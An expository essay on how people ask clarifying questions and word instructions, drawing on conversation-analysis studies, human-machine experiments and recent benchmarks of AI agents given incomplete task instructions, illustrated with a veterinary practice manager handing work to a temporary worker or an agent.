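Dingemanse and colleagues counted the repairs that listeners started in 48.5 hours of informal conversation among families and friends. The conversations were in 12 languages from five continents, including Argentine Sign Language. Listeners started 2,053 repairs, about one every 1.4 minutes. On average, 92% of the repairs in each language began with one of three types of question.

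| Type of question | Example | What the listener must know | What the speaker usually has to supply | Average length of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "Huh?" | Only that something went wrong | The whole utterance again | 3.7 characters |
| About one part | "Who?" | Which part is unclear | That part | 10.4 characters |
| Offered interpretation | "She had a boy?" | A likely meaning | "Yeah" | 13.0 characters |

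A more specific question takes the listener more work to ask but leaves the speaker less to do in reply. Listeners in all 12 languages tended to ask the most specific question they could, even though an open one such as "Huh?" would have been less work. Dingemanse and colleagues estimate a 39% chance that the question is open when nothing interferes, 78% when there is background noise, and 76% when the listener is busy with something else. If one question doesn't solve the problem, the next has only a 17% to 20% chance of being open.

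Dingemanse and colleagues conclude that specific questions keep the pair's combined effort as low as possible. Specific questions clearly shift work from the speaker to the listener, but it's less clear that they reduce the total. In the data, the question and answer together were about as long as the utterance they repaired, for all three types of question.

The shift matters when the speaker is busier than the listener. If the worker asks "What does cashing up mean?", the manager has to dictate the long note after all. "Does the float count as takings?" and "I've left the float out of the takings, is that right?" each need only a one-word answer. But a novice who doesn't know that a till starts the day with a float can't ask either question. So the workers who most need help will tend to ask the questions that take the manager longest to answer.

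The drawback of offering an interpretation is that it may be wrong. Suppose a question about one part takes 1 unit of effort to ask and 2 to answer. An interpretation takes 2 units to offer and half a unit to confirm or reject, plus 2 more from the manager if it is wrong. To minimize their combined effort, the worker should offer an interpretation only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. If only the manager's effort counts, the threshold falls to 25%. A worker who wants to save the manager effort will therefore offer guesses that they are far from sure about, so the manager will need to read them before replying "yes".

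Questions can also reveal the speaker's mistakes. In one of Schegloff and colleagues' examples, a student says she is home by ten past one on certain days. Her friend repeats the time as a question, and she corrects it to two o'clock, because ten past one is when her class ends. A worker who calls to check "half past five for the card terminal?" might likewise discover that the manager wrote down the wrong time.

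The rate of one repair every 1.4 minutes covers every kind of trouble with hearing or understanding, such as a word lost under kitchen noise, and leaves out misunderstandings that nobody noticed. It therefore doesn't measure how often people ask about incomplete instructions. Friends and relatives also have less reason than a temporary worker to worry about looking slow.

The Lego experiment has the opposite weakness. Clark and Krych could count every wrong block, but few people have to copy models they can't see as part of their work. Holler and Kuhlen ask researchers to develop experiments that include the defining features of conversation without giving up control. *Why conversation is more like a dance than an exchange of words*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, describes their review as a call to move beyond isolated tasks.

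### How the medium changes the cost of a question

A question that takes two seconds to ask and answer across a table can take a day by letter. Clark and Brennan divide the work of communicating into 11 parts, which they call costs. The speaker plans and produces the words, and the listener receives and understands them. The remaining costs fall on both people and include starting a conversation, waiting, changing speakers, showing things, and dealing with mistakes.

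Speakers balance careful wording against delay and the need for later repair. In face-to-face talk, even a short silence can suggest that the speaker has finished or dropped out, so speakers start before they have found the best words and repair them as they go. The reader of a letter doesn't see the writer pause, so the writer can polish every sentence. Replies to letters are slow, so people also try to get more done in each one.

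Timing also matters, because a listener on the telephone can say "okay" the moment they understand, while in typed chat the same "okay" may interrupt the other person or arrive a sentence late. Telephone callers also split difficult information into short pieces and check each one. In British calls to directory enquiries, callers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. As with Ben's description of his blocks, this lets the other person hear a mistake that the speaker hasn't noticed.

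A short note from a manager makes more sense if the worker can phone with questions than if the manager answers email once a day. By email, an open question and two follow-ups could take three days. The worker should send all the questions together, make each as specific as possible, and say what they will do while they wait. But some questions occur to people only after they see the answer to an earlier one, so a single email can't replace a conversation.

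Clark and Brennan predicted how people would respond to these costs but didn't measure them. Their 1991 list of media includes answering machines and typed conferences between computer terminals. A modern messaging app doesn't fit any of their categories, because its users can revise a message before sending it, reread it later, get a reply in seconds and attach a photograph. The separate costs are still useful for comparing media, more so than the categories.

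### Hearing every word but being unable to ask

An overhearer hears the same words as the person addressed but can't influence them. Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, found that overhearers misunderstood more often than addressees did. Clark and Krych connect this to the speaker's monitoring of the addressee's understanding. The speaker moves on when the addressee has understood, so an overhearer who needed one more detail doesn't get it.

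In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, 60 participants recalled 60 conversations after a short delay. Overhearers also recalled less of the content than speakers and addressees did, and were worse at attributing it to the right person.

These results suggest that a recording of the manager's handover with the regular receptionist will be of limited help to the temporary worker, because the receptionist will say "yes, got it" at points where the newcomer is lost. It may still be better than a recording of the manager talking alone. In *Listening in on Monologues and Dialogues*, Fox Tree (1999) had people identify abstract shapes from descriptions they overheard. They did better when they heard two people discussing the shapes than one person describing them. In follow-up work, she attributed this to hearing more than one point of view.

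### Planning for readers or waiting for their questions

A speaker can adjust to an audience in advance or after it responds. Rogers, Fay and Maybery (2013), in *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion*, tried to separate the two by changing the size of the audience. In their first experiment, 100 students wrote descriptions of 18 abstract shapes, some for themselves and others for one, four or nine other people. Students writing for other people wrote more than those writing for themselves, but the number of readers made no difference.

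Rogers and colleagues' students knew nothing about their readers except how many there were. Nobody told them what would happen if a reader misunderstood, so they had little reason to write more for nine readers than for one. Writers and speakers do plan ahead when they know something more useful about their audience, as Yoon's directors did. In a 1968 study by Kingsbury, people gave longer and more detailed directions to someone who seemed to be from out of town than to someone who seemed local.

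In the second experiment, directors described the shapes by text chat to one, two or four matchers in the same room, who could type back. The directors' first messages averaged 13.8 words for one matcher, 12.0 for two and 10.2 for four, differences that could be due to chance. These messages were shorter than the descriptions that students in the first experiment wrote for audiences of the same size, and about as long as the ones students wrote for themselves.

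The adjustment came afterwards, during the conversation. In larger groups, directors wrote more in total and matchers contributed a larger share of the words. In the first round, matchers wrote 16% of the words in pairs and 33% in groups of five.

Rogers and colleagues then gave the descriptions to 175 new students, who had to match them to the shapes. The students did better with descriptions written for other people than with those the writers had meant for themselves. They did better still with the chat transcripts, as Fox Tree's results would suggest. The transcripts were longer than the descriptions, but length alone does not seem to explain the difference, because transcripts from larger groups were even longer and no easier to understand. The manager could apply this by leaving the worker a list of earlier temps' questions with the answers.

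Descriptions can get shorter with repetition even without feedback. In the first experiment, they shortened over four rounds although nobody had responded to them. Galati and Brennan cite earlier work in which repeated descriptions shortened much less for a silent listener, an imaginary one or a tape recorder than for a partner who could respond. A manager who rewrites the same note for each new temp may gradually trim it simply because they have written it before, without any sign that the temps understood it.

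Rogers and colleagues describe the adjustment in the chat experiment as "non-strategic", meaning that directors responded to feedback without having planned for the group's size. That description fits the extra words the directors wrote later, but their short first messages could well have been a strategy of starting with a rough attempt, as Clark and Brennan describe.

The directors could count on a response because a trial ended only when every matcher had typed "Got it", but the manager can't be sure the temporary worker will respond. A manager who usually gives instructions by chat may, out of habit, leave the worker a note as short as a chat message. If the worker then doesn't call, they have only a note about as detailed as a reminder the manager would write for personal use.

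## Experiments on how people instruct machines

Suppose the veterinary practice stops hiring temporary receptionists and gives the evening routine to an AI agent that can use the till software and send email. The manager is still writing instructions for a stranger, but can no longer assume that the stranger knows what most receptionists know. Psychologists studied how people adjust to machines long before such agents existed. Their early experiments measured how much speakers' wording depends on their beliefs about the machine, regardless of what it does.

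### The same replies under different labels

A person may talk differently to a computer because they think it is limited, or because it answers oddly. To separate these causes, researchers can have a computer program give everyone the same scripted replies, but tell some participants that the replies come from a person and the rest that they come from a computer. Any difference in wording between the groups must then come from what they believe. *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) calls this a "reverse Wizard of Oz" design, because in the usual Wizard of Oz study a hidden person pretends to be the computer.

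In a 2004 experiment, participants and an unseen partner took turns naming pictures by typing. Each object had a usual name, such as "bench", and an unusual but acceptable one, such as "seat". Participants named an object twice and saw both times that the partner had picked the right picture. The partner then used the unusual name for it. When participants next had to name the object, they switched to the partner's word 67% of the time if they thought the partner was a computer, but only 15% if they thought it was a person.

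Reusing a partner's word is cautious, because the partner presumably understands a word it has just used. Politeness doesn't explain the difference, since people would probably be at least as polite to a person as to a machine. The participants needed less caution than they seemed to think, because they had already seen their own word work twice.

In a 2006 experiment, all the participants knew they were dealing with a computer, and the program was identical for everyone except for its start-up screen. Some saw a "Basic version" with a 1987 copyright date and a made-up magazine review that praised its low price. Others saw an "Advanced version: Professional edition" with a current date and a review that praised its sophisticated technology. Participants rated the advanced version as more competent and copied the basic version's words more.

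*The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments. In both typed and spoken exchanges, people copied their partner's words more when they believed the partner was a computer rather than a human, and more when the computer seemed less capable.

People were quicker to revise their beliefs about a human partner than about a computer. In a related study, participants who got no feedback copied their partner's words more when they thought the partner was a non-native speaker of English than when they thought the partner was a native speaker. The difference disappeared when they saw that the partner had understood their own words. Similar feedback from a supposed computer didn't have this effect.

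These experiments are dated, because few of the participants can have had much experience with a computer that held a conversation. They still show that a label can affect how people talk to a machine even when the machine's behaviour contradicts the label.

### What later experiments found

Later work on voices did not find the same effect. *Let's Talk about Dialogue* summarizes research in which people rated a robotic voice as less competent and less flexible than a more human-sounding one, but copied the words and sentence structures of both equally. They also copied computers no more than they copied other people. Hearing a word makes it easier to say again, whatever the speaker thinks of the partner, and this may account for much of the copying. The amount of copying is therefore an uncertain guide to what people believe about a machine.

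Loy and Demberg (2023), in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, measured how listeners adjust to a partner. Each listener saw a table from above, with the partner sometimes sitting on the opposite side. The partner asked for one of two identical objects, for example "the stapler on the right", which could mean the listener's right or the partner's. In a similar 2011 experiment, Duran and colleagues found that more listeners took the partner's point of view when they thought the partner was a computer. Loy and Demberg, who collected their data in 2021 and 2022, found that fewer listeners did so when they thought the partner was a computer.

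| Ambiguous words | Partners compared | Listeners who mostly used their own point of view |
|---|---|---|
| "Left" and "right" | Person, computer | 81%, 89% |
| "Front" and "back" | Person, computer | 8%, 31% |
| All four | Basic computer, modern computer | 38%, 60% |

Listeners seem to have expected a capable computer to do the work of describing things from their side of the table. (The difference in the first row is small enough to be chance, although a more detailed analysis of the individual choices did find an effect.)

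In both periods, people made more allowances for a basic computer than for an advanced one. Their expectations about whether a computer is more limited than a person may have changed, but the evidence for this is weaker because nobody ran exactly the same experiment at both dates. Loy and Demberg's basic computer also had a cruder voice, which listeners found slightly harder to understand, so people may have been reacting to the voice as well as to their beliefs about the computer's ability.

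Loy and Demberg also review studies in which people gave the instructions. In a 2001 study, people directing a robot often described a route one step at a time, such as "drive 1 meter ahead", instead of naming the object it should reach. These speakers took over the route planning, apparently because they doubted that the robot could do it. In a 2014 study, speakers describing where to find an object used fewer words with a robot figure than with a human one. They told the robot where the object was in relation to the furniture, but gave the human figure directions through the room. Other recent studies have found no difference in how speakers instruct robots and people, or have found that speakers still make more allowance for robots.

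### Measuring what people think of a machine

The Partner Modelling Questionnaire has nine items on competence and dependability, six on human-likeness, and three on flexibility. Researchers can give it before and after a task to see whether people's impressions of the machine change.

Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, used it this way in an experiment on hesitation. They also calculated how consistently people answered the items within each group, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. The competence items scored above 0.9 both before and after the task, but the flexibility items scored only 0.53 before and 0.76 after. A finding of no change is therefore weaker evidence for flexibility than for competence.

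People form these impressions partly from superficial features, such as a start-up screen or a robotic voice. Jacka and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a synthetic voice's accent can affect which words people choose when they talk to it. Becker, Doyle and Edwards (2022), in *Embrace your incompetence!*, argue that human-sounding voices and names lead people to expect too much. Human speakers reveal uncertainty through hesitations, tone and phrases such as "isn't it?", and the paper cites an estimate that disfluencies affect about 6% of the words people say. Most synthetic voices lack these cues, and Becker and colleagues think users take their absence as a sign of competence. They suggest that designers add some of them.

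Jacka and colleagues tested the effect of one such sign, hesitation. Participants from Ireland and a speech agent took turns naming objects on a grid for the other to pick out. The agent either spoke fluently or began its descriptions with "uh" or "um". The recordings were otherwise alike, and participants got no feedback on their choices. The analysis covered 56 people, 30 with the fluent agent and 26 with the hesitant one.

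The two groups rated the agent's competence about equally beforehand, but afterwards only the fluent agent's rating had fallen. Ratings of human-likeness and flexibility did not change reliably. Hesitation seems to have kept users' expectations from falling here, although Becker and colleagues had hoped it would lower them to a realistic level. Jacka and colleagues suggest that hesitation suited a game in which each partner could see only part of the grid. The participants had little evidence of how competent either agent was.

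The experiment also tested perspective taking, with a setup much like Horton and Keysar's triangles. Participants often called a ring "small" even when the agent couldn't see the larger ring beside it, and did so only slightly more often when the agent could see both. This difference was about the same with the fluent and hesitant agents, so there is no clear evidence that hesitation changed perspective taking, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect.

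The robotic voice and the hesitations affected the machine's ratings but didn't clearly affect how people worded their instructions, while the start-up screen affected both. A designer who raises a machine's ratings therefore can't assume that people will instruct it differently.

An "um" is useful to a listener only if it tends to come before mistakes. Jacka and colleagues' agent hesitated because it was scripted to, so its hesitations didn't indicate whether it was right. The fluency of a language model's text is similarly uninformative. An agent can report a wrong till total as clearly and confidently as a right one, so the manager can't tell from its prose which tasks it gets wrong.

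### How people word requests to language models

Early users of language models tended to instruct them as they would instruct people. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched people without AI expertise design prompts for a chatbot. The participants tried changes as they thought of them instead of testing them systematically, and they generalized too readily from the results. Their expectations from instructing other people also hindered them. Models then followed instructions much less reliably, so people today probably struggle less with the same tasks.

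More recent evidence suggests that people are less polite to chatbots but give them about as much information. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared customers' messages to human agents with customers' messages to chatbots. They had a language model score each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to people scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. The scores for informativeness and clarity differed by 0.5%, which could be due to chance.

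Leaving out pleasantries may be sensible. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) argues that people who mistake an AI partner for a human may do worse because they put effort into social conventions instead of adapting to what the AI can do.

Zhang and Yu didn't assign customers at random, so people may have brought different kinds of problems to chatbots and human agents. Their scores also don't measure whether customers said enough, since two messages can be equally informative and both leave out the order number.

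*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote more to an AI than to another person. Partners described tangram figures to each other, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students had, but swapped roles after each figure. Each pair was either two people, a person and OpenAI's GPT-5, or two copies of GPT-5. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. Each pair went through the same ten figures five times and saw after every choice whether it was right.

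| Pair | Words per description, first and last time through | Correct choices, first and last time through |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 20, then 6 | 81%, then 93% |
| Person and GPT-5 | In between, about 30 by the end | 54%, then about 70% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 58, then 56 | 56%, then 99% |

Human directors wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for other people. By the end, 83% of those paired with it had concluded that it was an AI, which may be partly why they wrote more. They may also have written more because their descriptions kept failing, or because GPT-5's own descriptions were long. A 1991 experiment by Brennan makes the last explanation plausible. People at first wrote shorter messages when they thought their partner was a computer than when they thought it was a person, but by the second half the length of their messages depended only on whether the partner's answers were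 long or short.

Jones and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to use short descriptions, to compare the figures to familiar things, and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. The messages in mixed pairs became about as short as those between people, and 59% of people took GPT-5 for a human, up from 12% with the ordinary instructions. Accuracy improved but remained well below that of human pairs.

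So the long messages were not the main obstacle. Two copies of GPT-5 could understand each other almost perfectly and still be hard for a person to work with. In the first experiment, 68% of descriptions in human pairs compared the figure to something, such as an ice skater, while only 5% of those between copies of GPT-5 relied on comparisons. The copies mostly described shapes and positions, sometimes adding a comparison. GPT-5 also often failed to adopt the short names that people proposed. Jones and colleagues suspect that the model and the human participants interpreted the figures differently, even after the new instructions made its style more human.

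Neither study can show whether people explain too much or too little, because that depends on how much the listener needed and how much effort the explanation takes to write and read. An agent doesn't get bored reading three pages, although extra requirements can still cause mistakes. If reading accounts for 1 of the 4 units of effort in the manager's long note, removing it makes the note worth writing whenever the chance that the reader is an expert is below about 82%, instead of 73%. So it may be reasonable to give a machine some extra explanation that would waste a receptionist's time.

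### Guessing what else a model can do

Isaacs and Clark's pairs could judge each other's knowledge of New York almost at once because someone who knows one landmark usually knows others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied whether people make similar inferences about language models. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and gave a new estimate. The survey produced 18,972 pairs of estimates, using questions from 79 sets of test problems in subjects from mathematics to law.

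For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They seem to have realized that an answer about one subject often reveals little about another. When they did change it, they were consistent enough for a computer program to predict which pairs would lead them to do so.

The danger comes when two tasks look related to a person but aren't related for the model. Vafa and colleagues measure how well a model $f$ does on the work that people choose to give it:

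$$\text{performance in use}=\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

Here $h(x\mid f)$ is the share of the work that consists of question $x$, and $t$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A better model raises $t$, but it may also lead people to give it questions it can't answer, which changes $h$.

In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics. Suppose there are ten questions of each kind. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers all ten correctly. The user gives the second model all 30, and it answers 20 correctly. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one loses more than 1, the user does better with the first model, even though it can do less.

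Vafa and colleagues used their data on people's inferences to compare real models. When mistakes did little harm, larger models matched people's expectations better. When mistakes were serious, the most capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because short interactions made people overconfident. Today's models answer far more of these questions correctly, so the measured size of the effect is probably out of date. The study also used single questions, whereas an agent must complete many steps, and failing at one can spoil the rest.

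The same error could affect the manager. Suppose half of all receptionists are well trained and succeed at any office task 95% of the time, while the rest succeed 30% of the time. Before seeing any work, the manager should estimate a 62.5% chance that a receptionist will balance the till correctly. If the receptionist first completes an insurance form correctly, the estimate should rise to about 79%, because a well-trained receptionist is more likely to have done that. Suppose an agent also has a 62.5% chance at each task, but success at one is unrelated to success at another. A correct insurance form is then no evidence that the agent will balance the till correctly. A manager who judges the agent as if it were a receptionist, and who checks only work with less than a 75% chance of being right, will stop checking too soon.

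Real models' abilities are surely related to some extent. But people know roughly which human abilities go together from a lifetime of experience, and they have much less experience with models. Asking the agent to explain cashing up won't solve this, because explaining a procedure and carrying it out in the practice's own till software are different tasks.

### When the model changes

Even an accurate partner model can go out of date when a company replaces the AI system behind a product. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues studied how much of the benefit of a better AI system depends on people changing their prompts. In December 2023, they randomly assigned people to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 or its newer version, DALL-E 3, without telling them which. Each person saw a target picture and had at least ten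 tries at writing a prompt that would reproduce it. Participants were paid $4, and the best fifth earned an $8 bonus. The analysis covered 1,893 people.

People using DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than the other group and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The gap in length grew with each attempt. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra words probably added description rather than padding.

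The researchers then ran each group's prompts through both models. DALL-E 2 users' prompts produced better pictures on DALL-E 3, and this gain accounted for 51% of the total improvement. The rest came from how DALL-E 3 users had learned to write prompts, though the prompts they wrote gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2.

A more capable person usually needs fewer words, but here users wrote more for the more capable model. The two cases involve different kinds of detail. An explanation of how to count a till supplies knowledge that an expert already has. A description of the target picture specifies what the user wants, which a model can't infer however capable it is, and a better model can use more of that description. The agent at the veterinary practice may not need an explanation of cashing up, but it will always need to be told that the card terminal shuts down at half past five.

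Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple model of how much effort a user should put into a prompt. If $\theta$ is the model's capacity, $s$ the user's skill, $x$ the effort and $k$ the cost of each unit of effort, the quality of the result is $1-e^{-\theta s x}$, and the best amount of effort is

$$x^*=\frac{1}{\theta s}\ln\left(\frac{\theta s}{k}\right)$$

In their formula, this effort rises as the model improves until $\theta s$ reaches about 2.7 times $k$, and then falls, although they state only that it rises. With $s$ at 1 and $k$ at 0.1, the best effort is about 3.5 when capacity is 0.2, 3.7 when it is 0.27, and 2.3 when it is 1. So the longer prompts for DALL-E 3 don't imply that users should write still longer ones for every later model.

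Software that rewrites people's instructions may not solve the problem. A third group used DALL-E 3 with its normal setting, in which GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt. The rewriting removed 58% of the improvement over DALL-E 2, because GPT-4 often added details or altered the meaning. Similarly, when Zhang and Yu rewrote customers' blunt messages in the style people use with human agents, a program trained on messages to human agents became 1.9% less accurate at identifying what customers wanted. Training it on messages in a wider range of styles raised its accuracy by 2.9%.

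Nobody in Jahani and colleagues' experiment switched from one model to the other, so the participants had no habits to unlearn. The result shows how much a user would lose by writing for DALL-E 3 as if it were DALL-E 2, but not how long real users keep doing so. The participants also saw a picture after each attempt, which made it easy to learn what worked. A manager whose agent sends the cash sheet straight to accounts gets much slower feedback.

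A new version of an agent can also be better or worse at a task than the old one, so earlier caution or trust may no longer be justified. A receptionist who balanced the till last month can almost certainly still do it, but the manager can't assume the same of an agent whose underlying model has changed. The manager could keep the records from ten past days with known totals and have the agent cash up each day again after an update. This tests the agent's ability directly, without relying on how it talks. The test is small, so a version that gets one day in ten wrong would still pass about 35% of the time.

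## Tests of AI agents given incomplete instructions

Testing an agent on the manager's ten past days with known totals would show whether it can cash up when it has everything it needs. To find out what an agent does when something is missing, researchers take a similar task with a checkable result and remove information from the instruction. They then compare the agent's success under three conditions: with the full instruction, with the incomplete one, and with the incomplete one plus a simulated user, usually another language model, that has the missing details and answers questions. The drop in success from the first condition to the second shows how much the missing information mattered, and the rise from the second to the third shows how much of that loss the agent recovers by asking.

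### One task before and after

Pu and colleagues used this design in LHAW, which contains 285 incomplete versions of long tasks. In one office task, the agent has to make a formatted copy of a spreadsheet. The researchers tried three ways of removing two details from the instruction, the color of the header cells and the alignment of the values.

| Version | Header cells | Cell values |
|---|---|---|
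| Original | Sky blue, with the exact color code | "horizontally centered in their cells" |
| Details deleted | Change the background color | "in their cells" |
| Details made vague | "a specific shade of blue" | "centered in their cells" |
| Generic wording | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned in their cells" |

Deletion produced an instruction to make sure that all the values are in their cells. Nobody would write that, and an agent may notice from the odd sentence that something is missing. Vague wording makes the missing information harder to notice. Across a larger set of office tasks, the model Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 30% after deletion, 28% with generic wording and 19% with vague wording. The manager is more likely to write "the usual form" than to leave a detail out of a sentence entirely, so the 285 versions, all made by deletion, may be easier than the instructions people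 write.

The last version in the table could also be meant to let the agent choose the color. An agent that picks a pale green has arguably chosen "an appropriate color," but it will fail any check for the original blue.

Pu and colleagues sorted the missing information into four kinds: the goal (what to produce), constraints (limits and methods), inputs (which files or data to use) and context (background such as jargon or how a company calculates overtime). They ran agents on each incomplete version several times. They called a gap critical if every attempt failed, divergent if the attempts ended differently, and benign if the agent reliably filled it by itself. They count a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeds, which is generous because a real user usually gets only one attempt.

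### Noticing a gap, asking about it and using the answer

An agent that can question a simulated user can still fail by not noticing that information is missing, by asking a poor question, or by ignoring the answer. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured each of these failures separately. GPT-4o reduced 500 reports of software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub to summaries too vague to work from. The simulated user had the full reports.

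In the test of whether agents notice missing information, each agent received either the full report or the summary and was told, with varying firmness, that it could ask questions. The table shows how often each model failed to ask about a summary ("missed") and how often it asked about a full report ("needless").

| Model | Missed, mild prompt | Needless, mild prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
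|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The models almost never asked questions when the prompt didn't mention asking. Encouraging them to ask usually changed how willing they were to do so, but not how well they could tell a complete report from an incomplete one. Llama went from asking about half the reports to asking about nearly all of them. Only Claude Sonnet 4 both asked about fewer complete reports and failed to ask about fewer incomplete ones.

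For the other two steps, the researchers required the models to ask questions. Qwen asked an average of 6.0 questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0, but they got about the same amount of new information. The two Claude Sonnet models tended to look through the code first, then ask only about what they hadn't found. In one task, where a function failed on a certain type of data, Claude Sonnet 4 asked which function it was and got the name. Llama, working on a different fault, asked about known workarounds, but the user had no information about them. Deepseek often asked how the code worked internally, which someone reporting a fault may well not know. The manager of the veterinary practice, for example, can say that the till total looks wrong, but probably not how the software stores it.

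When it could get answers to its questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many tasks as it did with the full reports. For Llama, the figure was 54%. Qwen sometimes asked which files it needed to change, received the answer, and then searched the code for them anyway.

These models are all old now. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones on 100 software projects based on jobs from the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request, questions a simulated client, and then builds the software without further help. In a separate run from the same conversation, it answers about five questions on what the client wants, so the researchers can tell a misunderstanding from a coding failure.

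GPT-6 Astra delivered software that passed every test on 67% of the projects, Claude Opus 5 on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%. Their scores for understanding the requirements were 87.5%, 84.0% and 84.3%. Even GPT-6 Astra had, on average, more than half a requirement per project wrong or incomplete, enough to account for many of its 33 failures. Li and colleagues explicitly told the agents to clarify the request before they started, so the results show that newer models can ask useful questions when told to, but not whether they notice when they need to ask.

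### How much success a question recovers

In LHAW, the agents could decide whether to ask questions. Pu and colleagues tested five models released in late 2025 (four on the coding tasks). The table gives the models' average results, except in the last column, which gives the range.

| Tasks | Full instructions | Incomplete, no user | Incomplete, with user | Attempts in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
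| Tool use | 96% | 44% | 73% | 50–97% |
| Office work | 66% | 30% | 37% | 18–87% |
| Coding | 91% | 73% | 79% | 0–81% |

Asking for the missing information recovered more than half the loss in the tool-use tasks, but much less in office work. The benefit also depended on what was missing. In the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 gained about 41 percentage points from asking when a constraint was missing and 43 when an input was missing. It gained nothing when only context was missing, because it succeeded on 92% of those tasks without asking.

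GPT-5.2 asked questions most often on all three sets. On coding, its success rate rose by 22 points when it could ask, while the other models' rates changed by between −1 and 4 points. The 22-point gain probably overstates the benefit of asking. Without a user, GPT-5.2 scored exactly 0% on the critical coding tasks and exactly 100% on the rest, which suggests that Pu and colleagues used these same attempts to sort the tasks. Some of the failures must have been bad luck, since GPT-5.2 also failed 28% of the critical tasks when it had the full instructions. With three new attempts, it would have succeeded on some of those tasks even with nobody to ask.

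Agents also asked fewer questions when they were told the user was busy. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Its average progress through the tasks rose by 26 points with the attentive user and 17 with the busy one, so the gain was only about a third smaller with less than half as many questions. A manager can tell an agent when interruptions are welcome, which a temporary worker would have to guess.

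### Gaps that come to light during the work

An agent can't see some gaps in its instructions until it starts the task. A request to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database looks complete until the agent opens the table, finds a column of times, and needs to know how fast counts as quick. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five gaps like this. The gaps include missing facts, ambiguous requests, and contradictory instructions.

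Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, compared with 11% when it had only the written request. A test that counts questions only in the first three turns, as *Ambig-SWE* did, would miss most of the questions that an agent comes to ask while exploring.

To score the asking itself, Trinh and colleagues combine two quantities. Recall is the share of gaps the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a real gap:

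$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%.

| Model | Database: full information | Database: must ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Coding: full information | Coding: must ask | Coding: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 58% | 69% | 9% | 30% |
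| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 45% | 85% | 5% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 32% | 67% | 1% | 36% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 22% | 67% | 2% | 33% |

These falls are much steeper than in LHAW, mainly because the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. An agent also has to resolve every gap to pass. If a task has four independent gaps and an agent asks about each one 61% of the time, it will find all four in about 14% of attempts, and will do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. So Claude's 39% on the database tasks is roughly what an agent that notices most gaps would score.

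Ask-F1 penalizes agents that never ask and agents that ask about everything, but it doesn't account for how serious a mistake is. Failing to ask about a gap in the instructions lowers the score by the same amount whether the agent then deletes a customer's records or puts a column in the wrong order. The rule for when a question is worth asking would give the deletion far more weight.

### Which gaps lead an agent to ask

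In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service, with each job worded in 32 ways. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified what to act on, and whether a mistake would affect a contained test system or one that other people depend on. The agents could act without anyone's approval.

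Each time the object was made vaguer, agents asked questions more often. Vagueness about the action had a less regular effect. With Claude Haiku 4.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, the share of runs in which the agent asked a question rose from 30% to 34% to 63% as the action became less clear, then fell to 50% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing object gives the agent something definite to ask about. For example, it can see three old branches and ask which one the user means. When the purpose of the whole request is unclear, the agent may have no specific question to ask. The novice who doesn't know that a till starts the day with a float has the same difficulty.

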